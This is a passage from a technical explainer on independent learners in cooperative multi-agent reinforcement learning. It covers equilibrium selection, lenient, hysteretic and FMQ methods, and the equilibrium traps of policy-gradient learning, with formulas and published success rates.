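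Matignon and colleagues warn that a good schedule for one task may fail on another. Not every independent learner benefits from the feedback, either. The researchers also tested WoLF-PHC ("win or learn fast"), which changes an agent's policy quickly when the agent is doing worse than its own past average and slowly otherwise. It reached an optimum in every trial with k = 0 and in none with k = −100.

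Larger teams make the schedule harder to set, because global exploration, 1 − (1 − ε)^n, grows with the number of agents. If each agent explores in 5% of rounds, global exploration is just under 10% for two agents and 23% for five. Keeping it at 10% with five agents means each can explore in only 2.1% of rounds, even though there are 243 joint actions instead of 9. Matignon and colleagues built a version of the penalty game for larger teams. With fixed payoffs, their tuned Q-learners reached an optimum in every trial with up to five agents, but five agents had 80,000 rounds per trial, compared with 10,000 for two.

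### What makes an equilibrium safe

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced the terms payoff dominance and risk dominance, which describe the tension between a high reward and a safe one. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives every player a higher payoff than the other equilibria do. Risk dominance concerns uncertainty about what the partner will do. For a symmetric game with two actions, *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (2026) defines the risk-dominant action as the best response to an opponent that is equally likely to choose either. When the players' payoffs differ, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the losses each player would take by being the only one to deviate.

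Garrido-Merchán presents the two-action game behind the first payoff table above as a conflict between payoff dominance and risk dominance. In this game, the agents earn 0 if both play 0, K if both play 1, and −P if their actions differ. The product test does not support this description, because the product is (K + P)² for the optimum and P² for the other equilibrium. With K = 10 and P = 5, the products are 225 and 25, so the optimum is both payoff dominant and risk dominant. The same holds for every common-payoff game with two actions per agent and two equilibria of unequal value. If those equilibria pay H and L, with H larger, and the mismatches pay x and y, then (H − x)(H − y) is always greater than (L − x)(L − y). Agents can still get stuck at the worse equilibrium, but only if they start close enough to it.

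If the agents in the penalty game had only a and b, (a, a) would win the test by 100 to 4, but the third action, c, makes a risky. Suppose A is sure that B is aiming for an optimum but considers a and c equally likely. A's expected reward is then (10 + k)/2 from a or c and 0 from b. So when k is below −10, uncertainty about which optimum B will choose is enough to make b the best action for A, even though A is certain that B will not play it.

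### When noisy learners select the safe equilibrium

Learners that occasionally make mistakes can move between equilibria, and in the long run they may spend nearly all their time at one of them. Theorists call an outcome stochastically stable if the share of time learners spend there in the long run does not shrink to zero as mistakes become vanishingly rare. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang, 2026) describes earlier work showing that agents who maximise their expected payoff often end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium.

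Garrido-Merchán's example is the stag hunt. Two hunters get 4 each if both hunt stag and 3 each if both hunt hare. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets 1 and the other gets 3. Both hunting stag is payoff-dominant because it pays each hunter more. Both hunting hare is risk-dominant because the product of the hunters' losses from switching alone is 4, compared with 1 for stag. The hunters use log-linear learning, in which one randomly chosen agent at a time revises its action by the Boltzmann rule while the other repeats its last action. At a temperature of 2, they both hunt stag 26% of the time and both hunt hare 43% of the time. At a temperature of 0.1, they both hunt hare 99.995% of the time. Garrido-Merchán concludes that independent learners with persistent exploration select the equilibrium most robust to a partner's mistakes, even if another equilibrium pays more.

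However, the players in the stag hunt have separate rewards, and that condition matters. *Path to Stochastic Stability* (2018) covers games with a potential, a single function that changes by the same amount as an agent's own payoff whenever that agent switches alone. It recounts that log-linear learning in these games makes only the outcomes with the highest potential stochastically stable. In a common-payoff game, the shared reward is a potential, so those outcomes are the joint optima. The share of time the agents spend at each joint action is proportional to exp(reward/τ), where τ is the temperature. In the penalty game with k = −100 and τ = 1, they would spend 99.97% of their time at (a, a) or (c, c).

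Noise alone therefore does not push a cooperative team towards the safe equilibrium. Log-linear learners have two advantages over independent Q-learners. They move one at a time, and the one moving has access to the reward each of its actions would earn against its partner's present action. Q-learners explore simultaneously and have only reward estimates averaged over their partners' past actions.

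*Are Multiagent Systems Resilient to Communication Failures?* (2017) studies log-linear learning when one player cannot observe another and must substitute an assumed value for the missing information. It proves that in games with a shared reward, the stable outcomes can become arbitrarily worse, even if the unseen player is nearly inconsequential to the one that cannot see it. If the player assumes the best about its partner, a good equilibrium always remains, but the learning process may not select it. The hidden action does cause the failure here, since the same learners find the optimum when they can see one another.

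The agents' attitude to risk also affects which equilibrium they reach. Mohammadi and colleagues replace the expected reward with (1/θ) log E[exp(θR)], where R is the reward. A positive θ makes agents risk-seeking by giving more weight to high rewards, and a negative θ makes them risk-averse by giving more weight to low ones. They prove that in symmetric two-action games with a single population, risk-seeking favours the payoff-dominant equilibrium and risk-aversion favours the one with the best worst-case payoff. An equilibrium with both properties is stochastically stable for every θ. The optimum of Garrido-Merchán's two-action game has both properties, because both actions have the same worst case of −P.

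In the penalty game, a and c offer the highest reward, while b has the best worst case. With k = −100 and a random partner, an agent with θ above about 0.08 ranks a and c ahead of b. But in games with more than two actions, the guarantee for risk-seeking agents requires a single equilibrium with the highest reward, and here two are tied. As with the optimistic rule, seeking high rewards moves the agents away from b but gives them no way to choose between the two optima.

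### Learning a convention

A convention is a fixed way of acting that settles such a choice, like driving on the right. *Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates* (Boutilier, 1996) studies how agents could arrive at one through repeated play. The agents know the payoffs from the start, so they only have to learn what the others will do.

In the basic example, two agents each go left or right and earn 1 if they choose the same side. Each counts its partner's past choices, starting as if it had already seen left once and right once, and plays its best reply. If they match in the first round, they match in every later round. If they don't, both switch sides in the second round and miss each other again. Their counts are then level, so they choose at random again. This gives them a new chance to match every second round, and the probability that they still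 haven't coordinated after 20 rounds is less than 0.1%.

This happens more slowly when the two possible mismatches have different payoffs. If a match pays 4 and the mismatches pay 1 and 0, the agents start out favouring opposite sides. Their counts let them choose at random only in the sixth round and every seventh round after that.

Boutilier then hid each agent's action from its partner, so the agents saw only where everyone ended up. Because an action sometimes sent an agent to the wrong side, each had to infer what its partner had tried to do. After a mismatch in the first round, their beliefs no longer returned to an exact tie, and they kept swapping sides until an action failed. Boutilier tested failure rates from 1% to 20%. The more reliable the actions were, the longer the agents took to coordinate, because the failures served as exploration. Allowing agents to randomise between nearly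 equal actions also helped, as did a simpler way of counting that ignored prior beliefs about the partner.

Boutilier added a rule for eliminating optima so that an agreement becomes a lasting convention. After each round, the agents calculate how likely the observed outcome would have been under each optimal joint action, and they discard any action that makes the outcome less likely than another does. If both agents end up on the left, both commit to the left permanently, even if both had tried to go right and failed. The calculation uses only the outcome, which everyone sees, because agents that also used private knowledge of their own actions could commit to different optima and never reconsider. The rule cannot distinguish between two optima that lead to the same outcomes with the same probabilities.

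When payoffs are fixed, agents in the penalty game can use an even simpler convention. Once both have given up b, each repeats any action that has just earned 10 and otherwise picks again at random between a and c. On average, they need two attempts to match and incur one penalty. Neither needs to see the other's action or values, because both can tell from the shared reward that they have matched. Matignon and colleagues tested optimistic independent learners with a similar rule, under which an agent keeps its current action until a better one appears. These learners reached an optimum in every trial with k = −100.

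A convention learned in this way may not work with a new partner. Garrido-Merchán gives the example of two training runs of a matching game that both end in perfect coordination, but on different symbols. An agent from one run paired with an agent from the other scores 0. In the penalty game, an agent trained to play a and an agent trained to play c would receive k in every round, although each had earned 10 with its original partner.

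## Random payoffs: telling bad luck from a partner's mistake

In the climbing game, agents that rank actions by their highest reward prefer a, the right choice. This works because each joint action always gives the same reward, so any lower reward must come from the partner's choice. In many real tasks, rewards also depend on chance, for example because sensors misread. A high reward may then be luck, and an agent that cannot see its partner's choice has to decide which low rewards to ignore.

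### Distributed Q-learning

Lauer and Riedmiller (2000), in *An Algorithm for Distributed Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, built a learning method on the highest reward. In a game with one state, each agent has a current action and stores M(a), the highest reward that action a has brought so far. All these values start at the lowest reward in the game. Each round has three steps:

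1. The agent plays its current action or, with a small probability, a random one.
2. If the reward exceeds M(a) for the action it played, the agent raises M(a) to that reward. Otherwise M(a) stays the same.
3. If another action now has a higher M than the current action, the agent switches to it. If they tie, it keeps its current action.

The last step also makes both agents settle on the same optimum when several are equally good, as in the penalty game. The highest reward so far is the same for both agents, so when a new reward beats it, both switch in the same round to the actions they just played. If a later reward only equals the highest, neither agent switches.

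In a game with several states, the agent stores a value for each action in each state. It raises that value only when the reward plus γ times the best value in the next state is higher, where γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. This method provably finds an optimal joint policy in any cooperative game without chance. Because a partner's exploration cannot lower any value, the agents can keep exploring at a constant rate, without the slow cooling that plain Q-learning needed in the penalty game.

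### A coin flip at (b, b)

*Reinforcement Learning of Coordination in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Kapetanakis and Kudenko, 2002) studies teams whose members cannot observe one another's actions, and proposes two random versions of the climbing game. In the partly random version, (b, b) pays 14 or 0 with equal probability, and all other payoffs stay the same. The average for (b, b) is still 7, so (a, a), which pays 11, is still optimal.

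Distributed Q-learning fails here. The first time (b, b) pays 14, both agents switch to b. A reward of 11 can never beat the record of 14, so they stay at (b, b) and earn 7 per round on average. More experience makes this outcome more likely, because (b, b) has more chances to pay 14. In Matignon and colleagues' tests, the method found the optimum in every trial of the fixed game but in only 7% of trials of the partly random one.

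Wei and Luke got 28%, and their best exploration rate for the method in this game was zero. A lucky first draw would explain their result, as it did for plain Q-learning in the fixed game. Without exploration, the agents repeat the first joint action that pays more than 0. This can be (a, a), (b, c), (c, c) or (b, b), but (b, b) pays more than 0 only half the time. The chance that it is (a, a) is therefore 1/3.5, or about 29%.

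An agent can learn little from its own rewards about whether a low one came from bad luck or its partner's choice, and it can't tell from any single reward. If the row player plays b against a random partner, it receives −30 in a third of rounds, 6 in another third, and 14 and 0 in a sixth each. The zeros are bad luck, so it should count them. When it plays a, the low rewards come from its partner's choices, so it should ignore them.

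An agent that saw its partner's actions could keep a separate average reward for each joint action, and these averages would approach 11 for (a, a) and 7 for (b, b). Hidden actions therefore matter more here than in the fixed game, where an agent's own rewards were enough.

The agent may not need to know what its partner played, as long as it can tell when the same joint action comes up again. Matignon and colleagues describe a later method by Lauer and Riedmiller in which each agent keeps a numbered list of values, and all agents select the same number in each round. Each number then refers to one joint action, though no agent knows which actions the others take. The method is proven to converge and can handle random payoffs. But the list needs an entry for every joint action, so the method is impractical for large games with many states.

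### Two learning rates

Matignon and colleagues' own compromise, hysteretic Q-learning, gives low rewards some weight, but less than high ones. It uses a learning rate α for increases and a smaller rate λ for decreases:

If r ≥ Q(a): Q(a) ← Q(a) + α · (r − Q(a))

If r < Q(a): Q(a) ← Q(a) + λ · (r − Q(a))

Setting λ equal to α gives plain Q-learning, and setting λ to 0 prevents estimates from ever falling. For the climbing games, Matignon and colleagues used α = 0.1 and λ = 0.01.

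An estimate settles where the upward and downward corrections balance. If both agents always play b in the partly random game, this happens when α(14 − Q) = λQ. With their rates, Q is about 12.7, although the average reward is only 7. The agents therefore have no reason to switch actions.

Yet hysteretic learners found the optimum in 82% of trials, probably because of what they learn early on. Against a random partner, the same balance gives these values:

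| Own action | Row player | Column player |
|---|---|---|
| a | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| b | 6.13 | 5.33 |
| c | 4.17 | 5.42 |

Both agents rank a first, so most pairs probably reach (a, a) before they can get stuck at (b, b).

No single pair of rates makes both stages safe. Agents at (b, b) value b below 11 only if λ is more than 0.27 times α, but the row player ranks a above c against a random partner only if λ is less than 0.2 times α. An agent would therefore have to be more optimistic at the start than later.

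### Ignoring low rewards at first

Lenient learning adjusts this over time. Panait and colleagues reason that in early rounds an agent's partner is still trying actions that it will soon give up, so the low rewards those actions cause are a poor guide to later rewards. At first, the agent should therefore keep only the best of several rewards from each action, then count more of them as learning goes on.

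Suppose that in the fixed climbing game each agent keeps the best of three rewards from each action, while its partner plays at random. For action a, the chance that at least one of the three rewards is 11 is 1 − (2/3)³, or 19/27. The chance that all three are −30 is 1/27, and in the remaining cases the best is 0. The expected best reward is (19 × 11 − 30)/27 = 6.63. The other values follow in the same way:

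| Own action | Row player: best of three | Column player: best of three |
|---|---|---|
| a | 6.63 | 6.63 |
| b | 5.37 | 3.81 |
| c | 3.52 | 5.52 |

Both agents now rank a first, although c has the highest plain average for each of them. Keeping the best of two rewards would not be enough, because the row player would value a and c equally and the column player would still prefer c.

In the partly random game, the row player's best-of-three value for b rises to 7.51, which is higher than its value for a. The coin flip would therefore mislead an agent that stayed equally lenient forever.

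Wei and Luke's version of the method gives each action a temperature T, which starts at 50 and falls by 0.5% each time the agent plays that action. The agent always learns from a reward that is at least as high as its current estimate. It learns from a lower reward only with probability

1 − exp(−1/(κT))

where κ sets how long the leniency lasts. With κ = 1, a low reward counts 2% of the time at first and 63% of the time after the agent has played the action 780 times. Wei and Luke tuned κ for each game.

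Because each action has its own temperature, the agents can recover from an early mistake. Panait and colleagues describe a run in the fully random version of the game, where every payoff depends on a coin flip. Both agents first came to value b at about 14 and played it often. This lowered its temperature, so they began to count its low rewards, and its value fell. They then turned to other actions. They were still lenient towards a because they had played it less, so its high rewards raised its value, and both agents settled on it.

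Agents can also lose the optimum after finding it. In one of Wei and Luke's runs, action a had the highest value for both agents after about 2,000 rounds. By then they were no longer very lenient but were still exploring, and the resulting penalties drove them to (c, c). Wei and Luke's learner therefore stops exploring once its average temperature falls below 2.

How well leniency works also depends on the partner's learning method, which is usually hidden too. Two lenient learners solved the fixed climbing game in 9,999 of 10,000 runs. When Wei and Luke paired a lenient learner with a plain Q-learner that they had not tuned for the game, the pair succeeded in only 27 runs.

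### Counting how often the best reward comes

Kapetanakis and Kudenko's method, the frequency maximum Q-value heuristic (FMQ), keeps the ordinary average Q(a) and adds a bonus when the agent chooses an action:

E(a) = Q(a) + w · F(a) · M(a)

Here M(a) is again the highest reward from a, F(a) is the share of plays of a that gave this reward, and w is a weight. The agent applies Boltzmann exploration to E instead of Q.

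With w = 10 and a random partner, a scores 30.3 for both agents in the fixed game. The next-best action is c, with 18.3 for the row player and 23.7 for the column player. The coin flip at (b, b) doubles the highest reward from b but halves how often it comes, so the bonus for b and the ranking stay the same.

FMQ runs into trouble when (a, a) is random as well. These are the payoffs of the fully random game as Wei and Luke give them, with both outcomes in each cell equally likely:

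| | Column player: a | Column player: b | Column player: c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row player: a | 10 or 12 | 5 or −65 | 8 or −8 |
| Row player: b | 5 or −65 | 14 or 0 | 12 or 0 |
| Row player: c | 5 or −5 | 5 or −5 | 10 or 0 |

The average payoffs are the same as in the original climbing game. But FMQ now counts only the rewards of 12 when it calculates the bonus for action a, even though a reward of 10 is almost as good. The bonus falls by nearly half, and action a drops to last place for both agents.

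FMQ also depends on when the best reward first arrives. If an agent plays action a 50 times before it first receives 11, F(a) starts at about 1/50, so the bonus is tiny. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2008), in *A study of FMQ heuristic in cooperative multi-agent games*, found that with a constant exploration rate of 10%, FMQ solved even the climbing game with fixed payoffs in only 23% of trials.

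Their improved version, later called recursive FMQ, resets F(a) to 1 whenever an action brings a new highest reward. After that, F(a) moves a small step towards 1 each time the reward recurs and towards 0 each time it does not. The score becomes

E(a) = (1 − F(a)) · Q(a) + F(a) · M(a)

So the agent is optimistic about an action only as long as that action keeps producing its best reward. It also uses the tie rule from distributed Q-learning.

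If the pair is at (b, b) in the partly random game, F(b) settles near 1/2, so b scores about (7 + 14)/2 = 10.5. At (a, a), every reward is 11, so a scores 11. The method ranks the two correctly, but narrowly. If (b, b) paid 16 or 0, its average would be 8, still below 11, but its score would be 12, and the method would wrongly rank b above a.

### Success rates

The two main comparisons give the following results. Matignon and colleagues ran 500 trials for each figure, and Wei and Luke ran 10,000.

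| Learner | Tested by | Fixed | Partly random | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | Wei and Luke | 17% | 18% | 18% |
| Distributed | Matignon and colleagues | 100% | 7% | Not tested |
| Distributed | Wei and Luke | 100% | 28% | 39% |
| Hysteretic | Matignon and colleagues | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| Hysteretic | Wei and Luke | 100% | 75% | 26% |
| FMQ | Wei and Luke | 99.6% | 99% | 39% |
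| Recursive FMQ | Matignon and colleagues | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| Lenient | Wei and Luke | 99.99% | 99% | 90% |

Differences of a few points between the two sets of tests mean little, because Wei and Luke's runs lasted 15,000 rounds, compared with 3,000 to 5,000 for the methods from Matignon and colleagues in the table. The fully random games may also differ, because (c, b) pays 12 or 0 in Matignon and colleagues' 2008 paper, so it averages 6 instead of 0.

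Matignon and colleagues concluded in their survey that fully random games were still unsolved, but they had left out lenient learners, which they considered too hard to tune and equivalent to FMQ. Panait and colleagues' original lenient method had found the optimum in 93.5% of runs of the fully random game, compared with about 40% for FMQ. Agents can therefore avoid most of the failures in that game without any extra information, although they need thousands of rounds and suitable settings.

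With more agents, chance becomes harder to distinguish from the partners' behaviour. Matignon and colleagues added random payoffs to their larger penalty game. Hysteretic learners succeeded in 98% of trials with three agents, but only 14% with four and 56% with five. Recursive FMQ stayed above 90% in all three cases.

### Chance in games with several states

Recursive FMQ works only in games with one state, but Wei and Luke extended lenient learning to games with several. Each action in each state has its own temperature, and the agent compares its estimate for the action with the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Agents often visit early states more than later ones, so the temperatures in early states could drop before the agents have learned about the later states. To prevent this, each update moves an action's temperature 10% of the way toward the average temperature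 of the actions in the next state.

In one of Wei and Luke's games, the agents' first move determines their chance of reaching a state where they can earn 10. The chance is 50% after (a, a), 40% after (c, c), 30% after (b, b), (b, c) or (c, b), and zero if only one agent plays a. All three actions can lead to 10, so an agent can't choose between them by their best outcome. Averaging over a random partner's actions favours c, even though (a, a) gives the best chance. Lenient learners found the correct policy in 73% of runs, compared with 53% for plain Q-learners, which have no optimism, and 23% for distributed Q-learners, which have too much for this game.

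Seeing the next state can partly make up for not seeing the partner's action. *I2Q* (Jiang and Lu, 2022) assumes that the reward depends only on the states before and after a move. Each agent can then learn the value of moving from one state to another without knowing which joint action caused the move. For each of its own actions, the agent finds the most valuable state that has followed and updates the action's value as if that state always followed. In effect, it assumes that its partners will respond in the best possible way.

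If the environment is deterministic and has only one optimal joint policy, Jiang and Lu prove that all the agents will find it. To handle ties between optimal policies, they suggest adding a small random bonus to each state change and keeping it fixed. In their tests on 100 randomly generated four-stage games, more exploration made I2Q learn faster but made plain independent Q-learning worse, because I2Q's values for state changes do not depend on what the partners currently prefer.

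Chance weakens this guarantee, because the best next state may have been a matter of luck. If that state follows with probability P when the partners respond ideally, Jiang and Lu prove that the error in an action's value is at most

R/(1 − γ) · (1 − P)/(1 − γP)

where R is the difference between the highest and lowest rewards. With γ = 0.9 and a coin flip, this is about 9.1R. No error could exceed 10R anyway, so the bound says almost nothing in that case. I2Q's model also favours next states that occur often, which helps it to avoid relying on very rare ones.

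### Optimism as risk-seeking

The size of the learning rates, the length of leniency and the weight of the bonus all come from trial and error. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, instead derive optimism from the theory of risk. They define the value of a state as

V = (1/β) log E[exp(βQ)]

where Q is the value of a joint action and the average is over the joint actions that the agents might take under their current policies. When β is close to 0, V is the ordinary average, and as β grows, it approaches the value of the best joint action. The formula has the same form as the one for risk-seeking agents in the penalty game. Zhang and colleagues show that it is equivalent to letting the team switch to a better joint policy in its calculations, at a cost that grows with the distance from its current policy.

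This definition separates luck from a partner's choices. Q averages over chance in the environment, so (b, b) in the partly random game has a value of 7, and the optimism applies only to what the agents might do. However, an independent learner does not see joint actions, so it cannot calculate the average reward for each one. Zhang and colleagues' learning algorithm applies the exponential to each reward as it arrives, and they derive it for environments where state changes are not random. For agents at (b, b), it would give the coin flip a value above 11 once β exceeded about 0.215.

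The first test of the idea used exact values instead of estimates. Two agents each move around a ring of four positions, and their reward depends on where both of them are. The best outcome is for both to stand at position 2, but if one strays to a neighbouring position, both receive −10. Both standing at position 4 is a safer equilibrium with a lower reward. Agents that maximised the ordinary average spent most of their time at position 4, while the optimistic agents spent most of theirs at position 2.

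The second test used learning from experience. Two agents jointly control a table and try to keep a ball at its centre. These are the final scores over 10 runs, with β = 0.04 for the optimistic learner:

| Learner | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 169.2 | 1.6 |
| Hysteretic | 167.9 | 2.0 |
| Plain Q-learning | 167.1 | 4.1 |

The optimistic learner leads hysteretic learning by only 0.8% and plain Q-learning by only 1.3%. Each gap is about 1.5 times its standard error, so chance could explain it. The table also shows only the best of three values of β, and the other two scored 168.6 and 168.1. The optimistic learner's scores varied less than plain Q-learning's, but a task on which plain Q-learning does this well is a weak test of whether optimism helps agents escape a bad equilibrium.

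Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on this kind of optimism. If every agent plays a fixed action in each state, the joint policy has no randomness to be optimistic about, so V equals the ordinary value. Gradient-based learning can stop at such a policy exactly when the policy is a Nash equilibrium. Learning can therefore still end at a suboptimal equilibrium, and optimism can only make that less likely.

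## Independent policy-gradient learners: a proof that they can be trapped

Q-learners estimate what each action is worth and use the estimates to choose between actions. A policy-gradient learner adjusts the probabilities of its actions directly, making an action more likely after it brings a reward. Li and colleagues study teams of policy-gradient learners in games with one state. Each player observes only its own action and the shared reward, and is not told that other players exist.

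### The update rule

Player i keeps a preference H_i(x), initially 0, for each of its actions x. It chooses an action by the softmax rule with temperature 1, using its preferences in place of value estimates. The resulting probability of x is π_i(x).

After each round the player changes all its preferences, using the reward R, which lies between 0 and 1, and a step size γ:

If it played x: H_i(x) ← H_i(x) + γ · R · (1 − π_i(x))

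If it played another action: H_i(x) ← H_i(x) − γ · R · π_i(x)

Suppose a player with three equally likely actions receives a reward of 1, and γ is 0.2. Its preference for the action it played rises by 0.133, and its preferences for the other two fall by 0.067 each. The probability of the rewarded action rises from 33.3% to 37.9%. A reward of 0 would leave the preferences and probabilities unchanged.

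### One slope for the whole team

Let J be the team's expected reward when each player draws its action independently from its current probabilities. J depends on all the players' preferences, and no player can calculate it. Li and colleagues nevertheless prove that the players' separate updates together form an unbiased estimate of the gradient of J, which is the direction in which J rises fastest. "Unbiased" means that the updates point in that direction on average, although chance affects each one.

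The proof rests on the fact that the probability of a joint action is the product of the players' own probabilities. Only player i's factor depends on H_i(x). If H_i(x) rises slightly, the probability of every joint action that includes x changes in proportion to 1 − π_i(x), and the probability of every other joint action changes in proportion to −π_i(x). These are the same factors that multiply the reward in the update. Averaging the update over all joint actions therefore gives the slope of J, which simplifies to

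∂J/∂H_i(x) = π_i(x) · (Q_i(x) − J)

Here Q_i(x) is the local value of x. A player's preference for an action therefore tends to rise when that action's local value is above the team's current expected reward. The player's updates depend on local values even though it never calculates them, so averaging over the partner's actions can mislead it just as it misleads a Q-learner.

Li and colleagues also prove that, for any reward table, the average squared gradient over T rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/√T if the players use a suitable constant step size. This guarantees that the team reaches policies where the gradient is small, but not that those policies have a high expected reward. Because the gradient contains the factor π_i(x), it is close to zero near every deterministic joint action, including one with zero reward.

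### A game with a trap

The main example has two players with three actions each:

| | Player 2: 0 | Player 2: 1 | Player 2: 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Player 1: 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Player 1: 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The joint optimum is (2, 2). Actions 0 and 1 are interchangeable, so J depends only on q1 and q2, the probabilities with which the two players choose action 2:

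J = 0.9(1 − q1)(1 − q2) + q1q2

For player 1, action 2 has a local value of q2, and each of the other two actions has a local value of 0.9(1 − q2). The difference is 1.9q2 − 0.9, so player 1 becomes more likely to choose action 2 only if q2 is above 9/19, or about 0.474. The same condition on q1 applies to player 2.

Both players start by choosing action 2 with probability 1/3 (q1 = q2 = 1/3). Action 2 then has a local value of 0.33, compared with 0.6 for the other actions, so on average both players move away from it. As each player chooses action 2 less often, it becomes less attractive to the other. If the players followed the gradient exactly, q1 and q2 would shrink towards zero and the team's reward would approach 0.9.

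If both players raised their probabilities together from 1/3, J would fall only slightly, from 0.511 to 0.474 at 9/19, and then rise to 1. But near the starting point, each player's gradient points toward a lower probability.

The players start below 9/19 because each has a duplicate inferior action. With only one inferior action each, they would start at 1/2, above 9/19, and climb to the optimum. This agrees with the earlier result that random play cannot mislead both agents in a game with two actions each. Li and colleagues extend the example to m interchangeable inferior actions per player, any pair of which pays ρ instead of 0.9. The uniform start lies in the trap under a condition that simplifies to mρ > 1. With ten inferior actions per player, a reward just above 0.1 is enough to draw the players away from a reward of 1.

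### Which starting points lead to the optimum

An outcome's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which learning ends at that outcome. If q1 and q2 are both below 9/19, the players are in the basin of the inferior block, and if both are above it, they are in the basin of (2, 2). If only one is above, the result depends on which player crosses 9/19 first. For example, suppose q1 starts at 1/3 and each player is as likely to choose action 0 as action 1. Following the gradient exactly then leads to the optimum only if q2 starts above about 0.62.

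The first few steps can be a poor guide to the outcome. If player 2's probability of choosing action 2 starts at 0.7, it falls at first because player 1 seldom chooses that action. But player 1's probability rises past 9/19 while player 2's is still above it, and then both rise.

*Payoff-Based Certificates for Convergence to Pure Nash Equilibria under Replicator Dynamics* (Hirota, 2026) gives a test, based on the payoffs, for whether a particular start lies in a stable equilibrium's basin, the region from which learners converge to it. Replicator dynamics is a related process in which an action's probability grows at a rate equal to its advantage over the player's average payoff. A stable equilibrium attracts learners from some surrounding region, but stability alone does not show whether a particular start is in the basin. The test can confirm convergence even when one player is at first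 moving away from the equilibrium. For coordination games with two actions, it finds the whole basin. In experiments on random games, the share of the basin it found shrank rapidly as the number of actions grew.

### Learners that sample their rewards

Real learners do not follow the gradient exactly, because each update depends on the actions that the players happen to draw. A lucky series of rewards at (2, 2) could carry them out of the trap. Li and colleagues therefore analyse the sampled process, starting from equal probabilities and using a step size of α/(t + 1) in round t. They prove that if α is small enough, q1 and q2 both go to zero with probability at least

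1 − Cα²

where C is a constant that depends only on the table. They choose the limit on α so that this probability is at least one half. No amount of further play removes the risk, since the bound does not depend on the number of rounds.

Smaller steps raise the bound towards 1 because they average out the randomness of individual draws, and the players can escape the trap only through lucky draws. Lowering the step size to make learning more reliable would therefore make the players more certain to be trapped.

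In simulations with constant step sizes, the players also stayed near the inferior block. Li and colleagues tried five step sizes, with 80 runs of 3,000 rounds for each. With the best one, the final expected reward was still 0.092 below the optimum on average. The expected reward at the block is 0.1 below the optimum, so only a few runs can have escaped. When they subtracted a running average of past rewards from R, a common way to reduce noise, the shortfall was 0.096. The subtraction doesn't change the average direction of the update, so it cannot remove the trap.

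A further theorem covers any two-player table with a strict trap, which is a joint action whose reward is lower than the optimum but higher than that of every joint action one player could reach by switching alone. Every strict trap has its own basin, and learners that start in the basin stay there with a probability that approaches 1 as the steps get smaller. In the climbing and penalty games, (b, b) is a strict trap once the rewards are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The theorem does not determine whether learners with equal starting probabilities are in the basin.

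### Tables without a trap

Li and colleagues identify two classes of table in which the updates lead towards the optimum. In the sparse class, only one joint action earns a nonzero reward. A reward of 0 leaves the players' preferences unchanged, so they learn only from rounds in which all of them chose correctly. The probability of each correct action therefore never drops below its starting level. With a small enough constant step size, the expected shortfall shrinks at least as fast as 1/t. The permitted step size falls quickly as the team grows, from 1/96 with three players to 1/8,192 with eight when each player has two actions.

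In the second class, each player's optimal action beats its alternatives by some minimum margin whatever the others do. Averaging over the other players' actions cannot reverse the ranking, because the optimal action is better in every case being averaged. The example is an AI pipeline like the one described at the start, with four modules and three settings for each. Switching any module to its optimal setting raises the expected score by at least 0.12, even though mismatched neighbours incur a small penalty.

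The guarantee for this class is much weaker than the one for sparse tables. It covers a fixed number of rounds, and its constants worsen exponentially with the sum of the step sizes. With the pipeline's figures, the general formulas give a guaranteed improvement of less than 0.00001. In simulations of a game where the expected reward was the share of six players who chose the right action out of four, however, the average shortfall fell from 0.75 to 0.013.

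Random reward tables give some idea of how the method performs when nobody has designed the game. Li and colleagues drew every expected reward uniformly between 0 and 1 and started the players from random preferences. After 2,000 rounds, the average shortfall from the optimum was 0.041 for three players with two actions each and 0.070 for three players with three actions each. Some of this shortfall may be due to unfinished learning rather than traps.

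### A central optimiser in the same trap

Suppose a central optimiser replaces the players and is given the whole reward table and both players' probabilities, so that it can calculate the gradient of J exactly. If it starts from equal probabilities and climbs in small steps, it follows the average path of the independent learners, because their separate updates follow the same gradient, and it ends up near 0.9. Nothing is hidden from this optimiser, so hidden information cannot be the whole explanation.

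The optimiser fails because it moves only uphill and the players must draw their actions independently. With independent draws, it cannot make (2, 2) more likely without also making mismatches such as (2, 0) and (0, 2) more likely, at least until q1 and q2 are high. An optimiser with access to the table could look up the largest entry instead, but that would not be gradient ascent.

Without the second restriction, the average path no longer has the trap. A central learner can keep one preference for each of the nine joint actions and draw both actions together. The slope for (2, 2) is then p(1 − J), where p is the probability of that pair, which stays positive until J reaches 1. Li and colleagues ran this learner four times for 1,500 rounds. The final probability of the optimum averaged 0.74, compared with 0.000005 for independent learners. That average would fit three runs that found the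 optimum and one that settled on a pair with a payoff of 0.9, but four runs are too few to estimate a success rate. Garrido-Merchán draws the same distinction more generally, noting that a common-payoff game is an ordinary single-agent problem for a planner that chooses joint actions, but not for agents that learn separately.

As in the climbing game, giving the players more information about each other would not help by itself. A player that knew its partner's exact probabilities would still move away from action 2, because 1.9/3 − 0.9 is negative. Ranking actions by their highest reward would again work without any information from the partner.

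### Guarantees that stop at an equilibrium

Policy-gradient methods also apply to games with several states, where the main convergence results concern Markov potential games. These extend the potential games described earlier, with long-run rewards in place of single payoffs, and include every game in which all agents share one reward. When each agent climbs the gradient of its own reward, the team climbs the gradient of the potential, as in Li and colleagues' one-state games.

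Researchers have proved that independent policy-gradient learners in these games reach approximate Nash equilibria under conditions such as exploring enough to visit every state. Jordan and Kamgarpour proved the same kind of result for players that see only part of the state.

The one-state case shows why the theorem guarantees no more than this. If the partner's policy is fixed, J is an average of the local values of a player's actions, weighted by their probabilities. If no small shift in those probabilities improves J, no large shift does either, so the player is already playing a best response. Like Claus and Boutilier's convergence argument, this one considers changes by only one player at a time, so the theorem holds even if the team ends up at one of the joint actions with a reward of 0.9.

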